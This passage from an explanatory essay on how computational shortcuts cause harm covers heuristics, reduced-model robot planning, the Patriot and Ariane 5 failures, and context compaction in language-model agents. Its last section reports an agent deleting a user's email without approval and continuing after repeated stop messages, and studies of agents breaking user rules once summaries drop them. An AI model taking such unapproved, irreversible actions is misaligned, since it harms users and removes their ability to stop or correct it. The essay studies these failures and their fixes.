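Here *H<sub>B</sub>* is the set of heuristics that brain *B* can carry out, *s*<sub>0</sub> is what the person observes and believes at the start, and *E* is the environment. The first term is the expected value *u* of the decision or belief that the heuristic produces. The second is the expected value of what the person gives up by thinking, which depends on how long the thinking takes (*t<sub>h</sub>*), the mental resources it ties up (*ρ*) and what those resources would be worth if used on something else (*λ*). An agent can decide whether to keep thinking by using the value of computation, which is based on the same kind of trade-off.

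Lieder and Griffiths accept that many of the biases Tversky and Kahneman reported are real, but explain them as by-products of a sensible use of time. When people estimate a number, for example, they tend to stay too close to their first guess. A person who adjusts the guess step by step, and stops when another step isn't worth the effort, would make the same error. They present this approach, called resource rationality, as a method for building models of the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

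In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer criticises economists for turning Simon's bounded rationality into optimisation under constraints, and psychologists for turning it into a list of errors. He argues that both still take classical rational choice as the benchmark. He also expects some shortcuts to beat the full calculation even when thinking takes no time or effort, whereas Lieder and Griffiths's formula justifies a shortcut by the time or effort it saves. The two programmes overlap, though, because Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that simple heuristics can outperform complex procedures.

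One of the shortcuts that Lieder's group studied is similar to the pavement robot's. Participants chose among several bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the odds of each colour, but had to click to see each payoff. A computer search for the best strategy produced the rule of checking only the payoffs for the most likely colour and taking the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this rule for the problems it suits, which are low-stakes decisions where one outcome is much more probable than all the others. The robot's problem also had one very probable outcome, but its stakes were high.

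### Deciding from one sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how much thought a decision deserves. Suppose a driver has to reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. She imagines how the traffic might be today, with each possibility coming to mind as often as she thinks it likely, and chooses the route that is faster in most of these imagined cases, or samples. If the route more likely to be faster is the right choice with probability *p*, and most of her samples favour it with probability *q*, then she chooses correctly with probability

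$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

With a single sample, *q* equals *p*. If *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives an average success rate of 67 percent for one sample and 70 percent for three. The average would be 50 percent with guessing and 75 percent with exact knowledge of *p*, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first sample.

Samples also take time that could go to other decisions. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds who earns a dollar for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If acting takes one second, random guessing earns about $50. If the person also spends a second taking one sample before each decision, they can make only 50 decisions and earn at most $50. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, one sample per decision is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

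These results cover choices where an error loses at most one unit. They don't apply to a decision with a small chance of disaster, because a few samples will almost certainly miss it. If the chance is one in a thousand, a single sample misses it 99.9 percent of the time, 100 samples miss it 90 percent of the time, and 2,500 still miss it 8 percent of the time. Vul and colleagues cite a statistics textbook's advice that it may take 2,500 samples or more to avoid neglecting rare events.

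Lieder and Griffiths note that the best number of samples rises with the stakes. An agent with little time could also choose its samples differently. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people may be using limited time rationally when they give extreme events extra weight. A robot that can check only three outcomes could always include the worst one. It would then have to account for how unlikely that outcome is, or it might refuse to move.

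### A more accurate rule can do more harm

Suppose a delivery robot can use either of two rules to check whether its path is clear. Rule A is wrong 1 percent of the time, and its errors consist of failing to notice a person. Each costs 1,000 on average. Rule B is wrong 3 percent of the time, but its errors consist of stopping for shadows, at a cost of 10 each. The average loss per use is

$$0.01\times 1{,}000=10\qquad\text{for A, and}\qquad 0.03\times 10=0.3\qquad\text{for B.}$$

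Rule A is more accurate than rule B but does about 33 times as much harm. To do as little harm as B, A would have to be wrong no more than 0.03 percent of the time, which is slow to test. A rule with exactly that error rate would complete 10,000 trials without a mistake about 5 percent of the time, so even a perfect record over 10,000 trials gives only about 95 percent confidence that A's error rate is low enough.

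The tests of take-the-best count every wrong answer equally. That makes sense for comparing city sizes, but it makes the tests little help in deciding which rule a robot should use near people. Lieder and Griffiths's formula can weigh errors by how serious they are, because the value *u* can include the harm of hitting someone. B would then score higher than A unless A saved a great deal of time. But an engineer has to include that harm in *u*, and has to know how often the errors will happen once the robot is in use.

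More generally, the expected harm from using a rule once is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,e(s)\,c(s)$$

where *P*(*s*) is how often the agent meets situation *s*, *e*(*s*) is the chance that the rule goes wrong there and *c*(*s*) is the cost if it does. Accuracy depends only on *P* and *e*.

### When a shortcut is likely to be safe

The sum above and the findings of the two research programmes together suggest four conditions for safety: the environment matches the one the rule was fitted to, someone or something notices when it doesn't, rare errors do little harm or can be reversed, and nobody is steering the agent towards those errors. Neither programme gives such a list, and the studies described here didn't test this one.

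A rule's past success predicts its future success only while the agent keeps meeting the same mix of situations. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced retail managers treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months, and that this rule beat a more sophisticated statistical model. The rule would work badly for a shop selling something that people replace once a year. Similarly, the fielder's rule works when the ball is already high in the air but fails just after the batter hits it, when the player should instead run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

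The fielder can notice a problem because he watches the ball the whole time. Take-the-best gives less warning because it stops at the first useful cue, even if all the others point the opposite way. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a more cautious version that stops only when two cues favour the same option, which suits people who don't yet know which cues to trust and can check them with little effort. The harm also depends on how quickly someone detects a problem. If a change in the environment raised rule B's error rate from 3 to 50 percent, the average loss per use would rise from 0.3 to 5. The extra loss would be 47 if the owner noticed after ten uses, and 4,700 if the owner noticed after a thousand.

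Detecting errors is little help if the first one is a fatal collision. It helps much more when someone can undo the error, or when the design limits the damage any one error can do. Splitting money equally among 25 unrelated investments sets such a limit, because the collapse of any one of them loses at most 4 percent of the money, however badly the investor misjudged it. A strategy that put half the money into the investment with the best estimated return could lose that half in a single collapse.

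All these calculations use averages, which stop being informative when someone else chooses the situations. For example, trusting people who smile may usually work, but a con artist can learn to smile to gain trust. If an opponent could make both rules fail every time, the loss per use would rise from 0.3 to 10 for rule B and from 10 to 1,000 for rule A. Tversky and Kahneman's five letters show how easy it can be to find cases where a generally sound belief is wrong.

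The most important of these conditions is probably that errors do little harm. If every possible error is minor, a poor match or a hostile user can still cause many small losses, but someone has time to notice and stop them. If one error can kill, the other conditions have to hold almost perfectly. The pavement robot's shortcut might be fine in an empty corridor, where a slide delays it by a few seconds, but it isn't fine beside a road, because the robot gets no warning before it slides.

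### Finding a suitable shortcut can be intractable

Ecological rationality explains why a rule works once someone has matched it to the right environment. Gigerenzer and others suggest that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, fitted by evolution and learning to the problems they face. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) proves that building such a toolbox is itself an intractable problem.

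Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate the proof and extend it. In their version, each heuristic is a short sequence of yes-or-no checks, where each check leads either to an action or to the next check. Another sequence of the same kind chooses which heuristic to use. They score a toolbox by

$$er=\frac{\text{number of situations where it selects a satisfactory action}}{\text{total number of situations}}$$

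and ask for a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. The number of possible toolboxes grows extremely fast. With only ten actions and ten features of the world to check, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ of them. With 40 features there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

Some huge sets of candidates have a structure that makes them easy to search, so size alone doesn't prove that a search is hard. The proof shows that anyone with a fast general method for finding good toolboxes could also quickly solve a network problem known to be NP-hard. *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), a news article about the result, points out that this puts toolbox-building in the same class as the travelling salesman problem. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in polynomial time. The problem remains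 hard even with a low minimum score or a guarantee that a good toolbox exists.

Rich and colleagues also considered an agent that already has a good toolbox and faces only one small change in its environment. Finding a new toolbox is still NP-hard, because even a small change in the environment can require the toolbox to be completely reorganised. A process that makes one small improvement at a time can get stuck with a toolbox that is far from good enough.

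Resource rationality has the same problem. Lieder and Griffiths say that people rarely have to solve the formula for the best heuristic, because evolution and learning have mostly solved it already. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Pachur had objected that in this style of theory, optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that evolving a resource-rational mind is intractable, just as evolving a toolbox is. A mind that always maximises expected value is easy to specify, because one short program can make it search through everything, but that program is hard to run.

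Defenders of the adaptive toolbox don't appear to have published a direct reply, but Rich and colleagues answer several objections they anticipated. To the objection that people plainly do use heuristics successfully, they respond that researchers chose both the tasks and the environments in the best-known examples, so these don't show that people find good heuristics in general. A stronger objection is that this proof, like the theorems about planning, concerns only the worst case. Rich and colleagues agree, and ask defenders to identify the features that would make real environments easier.

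The same objection limits what the result means for engineers. Someone designing a robot for one warehouse needs rules that work there, and can test them, rearrange the shelves or keep people out of certain aisles. The theorem doesn't show that this will fail, but it undermines the hope that a general procedure can reliably fit rules to any environment, or repair them after a small change. An engineer who adds a new type of shelf may have to retest all the rules, including those that seem unrelated to shelves.

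Even a successful search could produce a harmful toolbox, because the score counts every unsatisfactory action equally. A toolbox that chose well in 99 percent of situations would score 0.99 whether the remaining 1 percent were needless stops or collisions with people.

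## Planning with simplified models and rough arithmetic

The pavement robot plans with a reduced model, which leaves out some possible outcomes of the robot's actions. Reduced models became popular among planning researchers after 2004, when a program that used one was the surprise winner of an international competition. Engineers also simplify arithmetic by storing numbers with fewer digits or leaving out checks. Either kind of simplification can cause errors for years without doing any damage, as long as the errors don't change what the system does.

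### Planning for the most likely outcome

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein treat the robot's job as a stochastic shortest path problem, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when actions have uncertain results. The problem includes a starting state, one or more goal states, and the costs *C* and probabilities *T* from the formula for expected cost. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

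A reduced model has the same states, actions, costs and goals as the full model, but keeps only some of the outcomes of each action. The planner rescales the probabilities of those outcomes so that they add up to 1. The simplest version keeps only each action's most likely outcome and treats it as certain. This turns the problem into route-finding, which software can do very quickly.

The resulting plan covers only the states the agent can reach in the reduced model, so the agent has to replan if it ends up anywhere else.

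FF-Replan, the program that won the 2004 competition, reduced each action to its most likely outcome, used an existing planner called FF to make a plan, and replanned whenever something unexpected happened (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). Most of its competitors reasoned about the probabilities, but FF-Replan beat nearly all of them at stacking blocks and moving boxes, where a failed action did little harm and the program could continue from wherever it ended up. It failed on most attempts at problems with dead ends, such as one in which blocks can explode. Yoon and colleagues explain that the program does not account for these outcomes at all. The official entrants that did consider probabilities also failed on the exploding blocks, so a better model was not enough to solve that problem in the time available.

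A later version of FF-Replan kept every outcome but treated each one as a separate action the planner could choose. It outperformed all the official entrants in the 2006 competition, though Yoon and colleagues found that some of the problems with dead ends had become much easier. This version ignores how likely each outcome is, so it can choose an action that will probably end in catastrophe because it might work.

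Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, describe models that include anywhere from one outcome of each action to all of them. Their planner fully considers a chosen number of outcomes for each action, and allows for the others up to *k* times in a run. With *k* = 0, the pavement robot ignores slides completely. With *k* = 1, it plans for one slide but assumes that there won't be a second. They warn that plans based on single outcomes can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

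### When ignoring the slide changes the choice

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the robot a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Suppose that a fast trip costs 10, a slow trip costs 14 and a slide adds 100. These costs are invented. With the full model, the expected costs are

$$\text{fast: }10+0.1\times100=20\qquad\qquad\text{slow: }14+0.02\times100=16$$

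so the robot goes slowly. With the reduced model, it compares 10 with 14 and goes fast. Each trip then costs 4 more than necessary on average, and in a hundred trips the robot slides into the street about ten times instead of twice.

If a slide costs *c*, going fast is the better choice when

$$10+0.1c<14+0.02c,\quad\text{or}\quad c<50$$

When the cost of a slide, *c*, is below 50, the shortcut is harmless because the reduced model picks the right speed, even though it underestimates the cost of both. Above 50, it picks the wrong speed, and the expected loss per trip is 0.08*c* − 4, or 76 if *c* is 1,000.

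A model's accuracy can therefore matter less than whether its errors change the ranking of actions. Wang and colleagues would like researchers to evaluate world models by determining when an error changes which actions look best or possible, and they list this as an open problem. Finding the pavement robot's threshold of 50 required both slide probabilities and both trip costs, so it took nearly all the work that the shortcut was supposed to save. An engineer could do that work once in advance, but only for the streets and speeds they had thought of.

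For Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the side effect is having to replan in an unsafe place, not the slide itself. For a reduced model *M′*, they write the set of negative side effects as

$$NSE(M')=\{\,s' : T(s,a,s')>0,\; D(s')=\text{true},\; s'\notin\theta'(s,a)\,\}$$

Here *D*(*s′*) is true if a person has marked state *s′* as unsafe for replanning, and *θ′*(*s*, *a*) is the set of outcomes that the reduced model keeps.

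This definition is narrower than most people's idea of harm. If a slide cost 40, a robot with the full model would correctly choose to go fast and would slide on one trip in ten. The definition would count no side effects, because the robot would already have a plan for getting out of the street. The definition also leaves out the fact that the reduced model made the robot choose the more dangerous speed. That shows up in the cost of the trip, so a fair test of a reduced model has to measure both side effects and trip cost.

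### Using the full model only near danger

As a compromise, a planner can use the reduced model most of the time and the full model where it matters. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that the planner must add the extra detail before it reaches the danger. For example, a robot needs to start considering slides before it is in the street.

In this method, a person first describes the features of states where replanning is unsafe. The system takes short random walks through the problem to create small sample problems, solves these, and uses them to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. The planner considers every outcome of each action where this probability is at least 0.25, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

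They tested this by comparing the selective method with a planner that always considered one outcome and another that always considered two, in three simulated domains with 100 trials of each method. In the first, a parked electric car buys and sells electricity, and its owner may leave earlier than expected. The charging schedules came from four months of records at an American university. The second is a racetrack where a car sometimes slips or accelerates by the wrong amount, and the third is a sailing problem with a changing wind.

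The table gives the average number of side effects, the increase in cost over the best possible plan, and the time saved compared with solving the full problem. The first three rows are for one of the four reward settings in the electric-car domain, and the rest are for a racetrack called Ring-5.

| | One outcome | Two outcomes | Full model near danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: side effects | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 |
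| Car: excess cost | 28.17% | 48.42% | 7.04% |
| Car: time saved | 31.03% | 15.96% | 21.47% |
| Ring-5: side effects | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 |
| Ring-5: excess cost | 58.25% | 30.45% | 17.17% |
| Ring-5: time saved | 99.55% | 82.91% | 94.35% |

In the electric-car setting, the selective method eliminated the side effects and three-quarters of the excess cost, but gave up about a third of the time saving. It also had no side effects in the other three car settings. On Ring-5, the two-outcome planner had fewer side effects, but its plans cost more and took longer to compute. Someone who cared mainly about never replanning at a bad moment would choose the two-outcome planner there.

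But considering two outcomes everywhere didn't reliably improve on considering one, evidently because a planner that considers more outcomes can do worse if they are the wrong ones. In one sailing problem, considering two everywhere raised the number of side effects from 9.59 to 33.15, while the selective method reduced it to 1.11.

The selective method could also miss serious hazards. The pavement robot's chance of sliding in one fast movement is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.25, but its chance of sliding at least once in three fast movements in a row is about 0.27 (1 − 0.9³). The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is, so the planner treats a 1 percent chance of killing someone the same as a 1 percent chance of a scratch. An engineer could set a lower threshold for worse outcomes, but the planner would then use the full model more often and save less time.

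A person also has to describe the unsafe states in advance. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein left automatic detection of risks to future work, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots whose behaviour people can verify, still treats detecting when a model leaves out something consequential as a challenge. One of its suggestions is to let failures guide the search for missing details. For example, a robot that repeatedly fails to find a way to grasp an object could inspect the object's surroundings. This seems sensible for grasping, but the pavement robot would have to slide into traffic before it had a failure to guide its search.

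### Proving that a shortcut makes no difference

Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to list the dangers. They study robots that can't be sure where they are, so a full plan has to allow for everything the robot might observe. Their planner calculates two simpler values for each action. One assumes that the robot will ignore some of its future observations, which gives a lower bound on the action's true value because a robot with less information can't expect to do better. The other assumes that the robot will sometimes know its exact state, which gives an upper bound.

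If the lower bound for one action is at least as high as the upper bounds for all the others, that action is also best in the full problem. If the bounds overlap, the planner puts some of the detail back and tries again. In a simulated navigation task, planning this way took 20.66 seconds instead of 345.9 and earned an average reward of 12.50 instead of 12.64. In a second task, the robot skipped replanning at 24 percent of its steps because the bounds had already identified the best next action for the observations it was most likely to make.

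The pavement robot could use a similar test. Suppose it knows the odds of a slide, but knows only that the penalty for one is at most *m*. The total penalty for going fast is at most 10 + 0.1*m*, and the total for going slowly is at least 14. If *m* is 40 or less, the robot can go fast without working out the actual penalty for a slide. If *m* is between 40 and 50, the bounds overlap and the robot does the full calculation, even though going fast would have been right. For a street, *m* is far higher, and the test would correctly rule out the shortcut.

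The proof that the action is the same applies only to exact bounds. A practical planner estimates the bounds by sampling, so it can still be wrong with some probability. The proof also compares the shortcut only with the supplied full model. If that model doesn't include slides, the method will reproduce the mistake.

A system can also predict the relevant outcomes and then discard them. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated walking robots with damage such as weakened motors. Each robot had to choose between a direct route over hazards, a mixed route and a long detour. In one design, a learned component gave the planner only a preference score for each route. In others, it gave the planner predictions of whether the robot could complete each route and how long it would take. The researchers adjusted every design so that, on average, a robot chose a route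 beyond its abilities on at most 5 percent of missions. The four-legged robots then turned down about 32 percent of missions when the planner had only preference scores, and 7 to 8 percent when it had predictions. For humanoid robots, the figures were 57 percent and 35 to 36 percent.

When the favourite route was too risky, the planner with predictions could switch to another, while the planner with only preferences had to give up. Training the preferences with a fixed penalty for impossible routes removed much of this disadvantage, but the best penalty changed with the risk limit. The pavement robot would face a similar problem if it moved from an empty corridor to a street. It could repeat the comparison with a higher value of *c* if it had stored the odds of a slide, but not if it had stored only "go fast".

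### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Rounding a number can do the same kind of damage as leaving out an outcome. Developers round the numbers inside language models to save memory, but the best-documented cases of harm from rounding are two accidents from the 1990s. Both involved automatic systems that acted on their own calculations, though neither system was AI in the modern sense.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

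When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. This saved work but required the prediction to be right.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one-third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest, which made every time too short by about one part in a million. The error grew the longer the system ran:

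| Hours running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The truncation should hardly have mattered. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system started. If the measured times of both pulses are too short by one part in a million, so is the interval between them. For pulses a second apart, that error would misplace a Scud by about two millimetres.

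Skeel found that the trouble came from an attempt to improve the arithmetic. When programmers modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast missiles, they added a more accurate way to convert the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they didn't put it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a rough time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. Either conversion would have been good enough if the program had used it consistently.

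The Patriot had the right goal. Its operators had set it to intercept missiles like the Scud, which is what the soldiers in the barracks needed. It also had an accurate count of time and a radar that could detect the missile. This was a shortcut failure by the test of whether the system could have found the right answer from its own data.

But a reboot, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, would have prevented it. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

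The Army also received a warning on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 percent, which takes about 20 hours because the shift grows steadily. Army officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. They wrote a correction, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but didn't say how long that was. US commanders had also decided against using portable data recorders because they feared these would shut the system down.

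According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, says the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and that the Army sent no alert to operators in the field. The dates may refer to different stages of delivery, but the accounts of the warning are hard to reconcile. The Army's investigators thought the software fault was the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know for sure. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds, so better arithmetic might have let the battery track the missile and still not have saved the soldiers.

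### The first flight of Ariane 5

The Patriot's error grew gradually, so anyone who measured it could have had warning. On 4 June 1996, a calculation failed without warning and destroyed Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to its inertial reference system, which measures orientation and movement. The system's software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion caused an error, and the software shut down the processor. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed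 unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because the project aimed to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity. They left out the other three, including the one that failed, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

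The belief had been right for Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that used nearly the same software, because its horizontal speed built up too slowly for the number to get near the limit. Ariane 5's horizontal speed built up five times as fast. No Ariane 4 flight had tested the belief at Ariane 5's speeds, though every successful one had seemed to confirm that the check was unnecessary.

The rocket's overall goal of reaching orbit was right, but its rule for handling errors is harder to defend. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults that a backup can cover. The Board called the shutdown the decision that "finally proved fatal" and thought the unit could have kept sending its best estimates. The rule is closer to a misspecified objective than to a shortcut, because people wanted continuous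 guidance from the unit and the rule required it to stop.

Information was also missing, because the companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. All three sources of harm contributed to the accident: a bad instruction, missing information and a computational shortcut.

The calculation that failed helped to align the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it continued into the flight so that controllers could quickly restart the countdown after a late pause, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its developers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have common software. The computer therefore used some of its limited capacity to run an unnecessary calculation unchecked. Switching the function off at lift-off would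 have freed processing time and prevented the loss of the rocket.

Protecting the conversion would probably have saved the rocket too, and keeping the processor running after the error might have as well. If any one of these three changes would have been enough, whichever one the engineers made first would get all the credit for preventing the loss, and the Shapley value would give each fault a third of the blame. The missing check is only one of those faults, so "a rocket lost to save processing time" is a poor summary.

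A ground test could have exposed the problem. The Board concluded that engineers could have fed the real unit simulated signals for the planned flight, but in 1992 the project had decided to use a software imitation of the unit in its full-flight simulations. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the real software with the actual trajectory. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response to the inquiry, commits the programme to testing the unit's electronics on real trajectories, switching off the alignment function after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

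## Compressed memory and weights in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models also take shortcuts with memory. The program that runs the agent replaces a long working history with a summary. Some software also discards part of the model's internal record of the text, and developers often round the numbers that make up the model. Scores on tests of general quality usually drop little as a result, but researchers have found that safety rules can fail even then.

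### How context compaction works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes how Pi, a coding agent, uses a language model. When the user sends a message, Pi passes it to the model along with a system prompt of fixed instructions, a description of the available tools, and certain files. The model may reply with a tool call, for example to read a file. Pi runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The user's next message then makes the conversation longer still.

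The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and a request that exceeds it fails. Most agent programs avoid this with context compaction. When the window is nearly full, they ask the model to summarise the work so far, then discard the conversation and continue from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary plus whatever has happened since, so a detail missing from one summary will usually be missing from all the later ones.

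The full conversation is often still on disk after an agent summarizes it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) considers an agent that rereads the conversation and writes a new summary for every request. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes each time. Agents therefore keep working from the old summary. If that summary omits a user's rule that is still in the agent's records, the resulting failure comes from a computational shortcut, not from missing information.

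Compaction can also improve an agent's work. Models tend to reason less well as their input grows, a problem developers call context rot, so a shorter history can help, just as ignoring some cues can improve a prediction.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, posted that her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, had started deleting her email (reproduced in Willison 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

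Her screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one to trash all emails older than 15 February except those on a list to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue attributes the deletions to compaction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents this as her explanation. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her account, because a model can produce such an apology whether or not the rule was in its context when it deleted the emails. The summary the agent was working from would be much better evidence.

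Even if Yue is right, compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after her new messages. In the standard design that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the program reads the user's next message only after the model has stopped calling tools. If OpenClaw worked this way, her messages may have been waiting in a queue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in her screenshot was just that word.

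Yue called it a "rookie mistake". In a reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she said she had become overconfident because the workflow had succeeded on her test inbox for weeks. But she could have learned little about compaction from those weeks if the test inbox never grew large enough to trigger it, just as Ariane 4's flights had never tested its software at Ariane 5's speeds.

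### Recreating the failure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang group that studied world models, recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with a simulated inbox of 460 emails. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent program compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent messages such as "continue" but never approved a deletion.

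The researchers ran the agent up to the point of compaction 20 times and continued each run in five ways, which gave 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries omitted it (37 percent). Each summary was used in five sessions, so these figures come from only 20 summaries. The experiment also had no comparison group that reached the same later stage with its full history. Before compaction, the agent was still on its first pass through the inbox and may have had less reason to delete anything.

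Wang and colleagues then studied a broader range of standing instructions, which they call side constraints. They planted 15 of them, such as showing the user a draft before sending it, in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the conversations with several systems. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived. Many more survived in shorter conversations, with about 90 percent surviving at 10,000 tokens in one set. The summaries were roughly the same length regardless of conversation length, so a longer conversation left less room for each detail.

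Users can make a summariser slightly more likely to keep an instruction. Repeating the instruction up to about ten times helped, and further repetition added little. One summariser kept 38 percent of instructions marked as important and 24 percent of unmarked ones. Telling the summariser to look for standing instructions also helped, but it still lost more than 60 percent of them in everyday chat conversations.

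Storing the instructions separately from the summary worked far better. A second, smaller model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a list, which the agent program attaches to every summary. More than 90 percent of instructions survived in all three types of conversation that the researchers tested, and processing 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

### When the rule survives the summary

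Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used a better comparison. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later gave them a request that would break it. The request was the same for agents that still had the full conversation and agents that had only a summary.

With the full conversation, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke rules 30 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from zero to 59 percent depending on the model. Violations occurred in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule and in 38 percent of the 315 where it dropped the rule. When Chen added the rule back to a summary that lacked it, the violation rate for GLM-5.1, one of the seven models, fell from 60 percent to zero.

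Compaction mostly returned these agents to their ordinary behaviour rather than turning them against their users. Emailing an outside lawyer is a normal thing for an assistant to do, and models that had never received any rule performed the forbidden actions 47 percent of the time. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for rules that the models' training already covered, such as not revealing someone's social security number. A test of general safety is likely to leave out the organisation-specific rules.

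The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time when it used its own summaries and 53 percent when it used summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 broke rules 93 percent of the time with its own summaries and 13 percent with GLM-5.1's. Chen ran only 15 episodes for each pairing, but the differences are large. Someone who tests an agent and then switches to a cheaper model for the summaries would have to test the agent again.

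Chen's remedy is to "pin" the rule by copying it word for word into the context after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. In a separate test of three models with pinned rules, the agents still completed 99 percent of the requests that the rules allowed. A rule in the system prompt was just as safe when the agent program preserved that prompt through compaction, but users often give their rules in conversation.

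### Why benchmark scores hardly move

Developers could easily miss all this if they judged compaction by how well agents complete tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long assignments, such as reproducing a research paper, and triggered compaction at different thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and at most two at the highest. Its scores barely changed, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse on one of the three benchmarks when it compacted more often.

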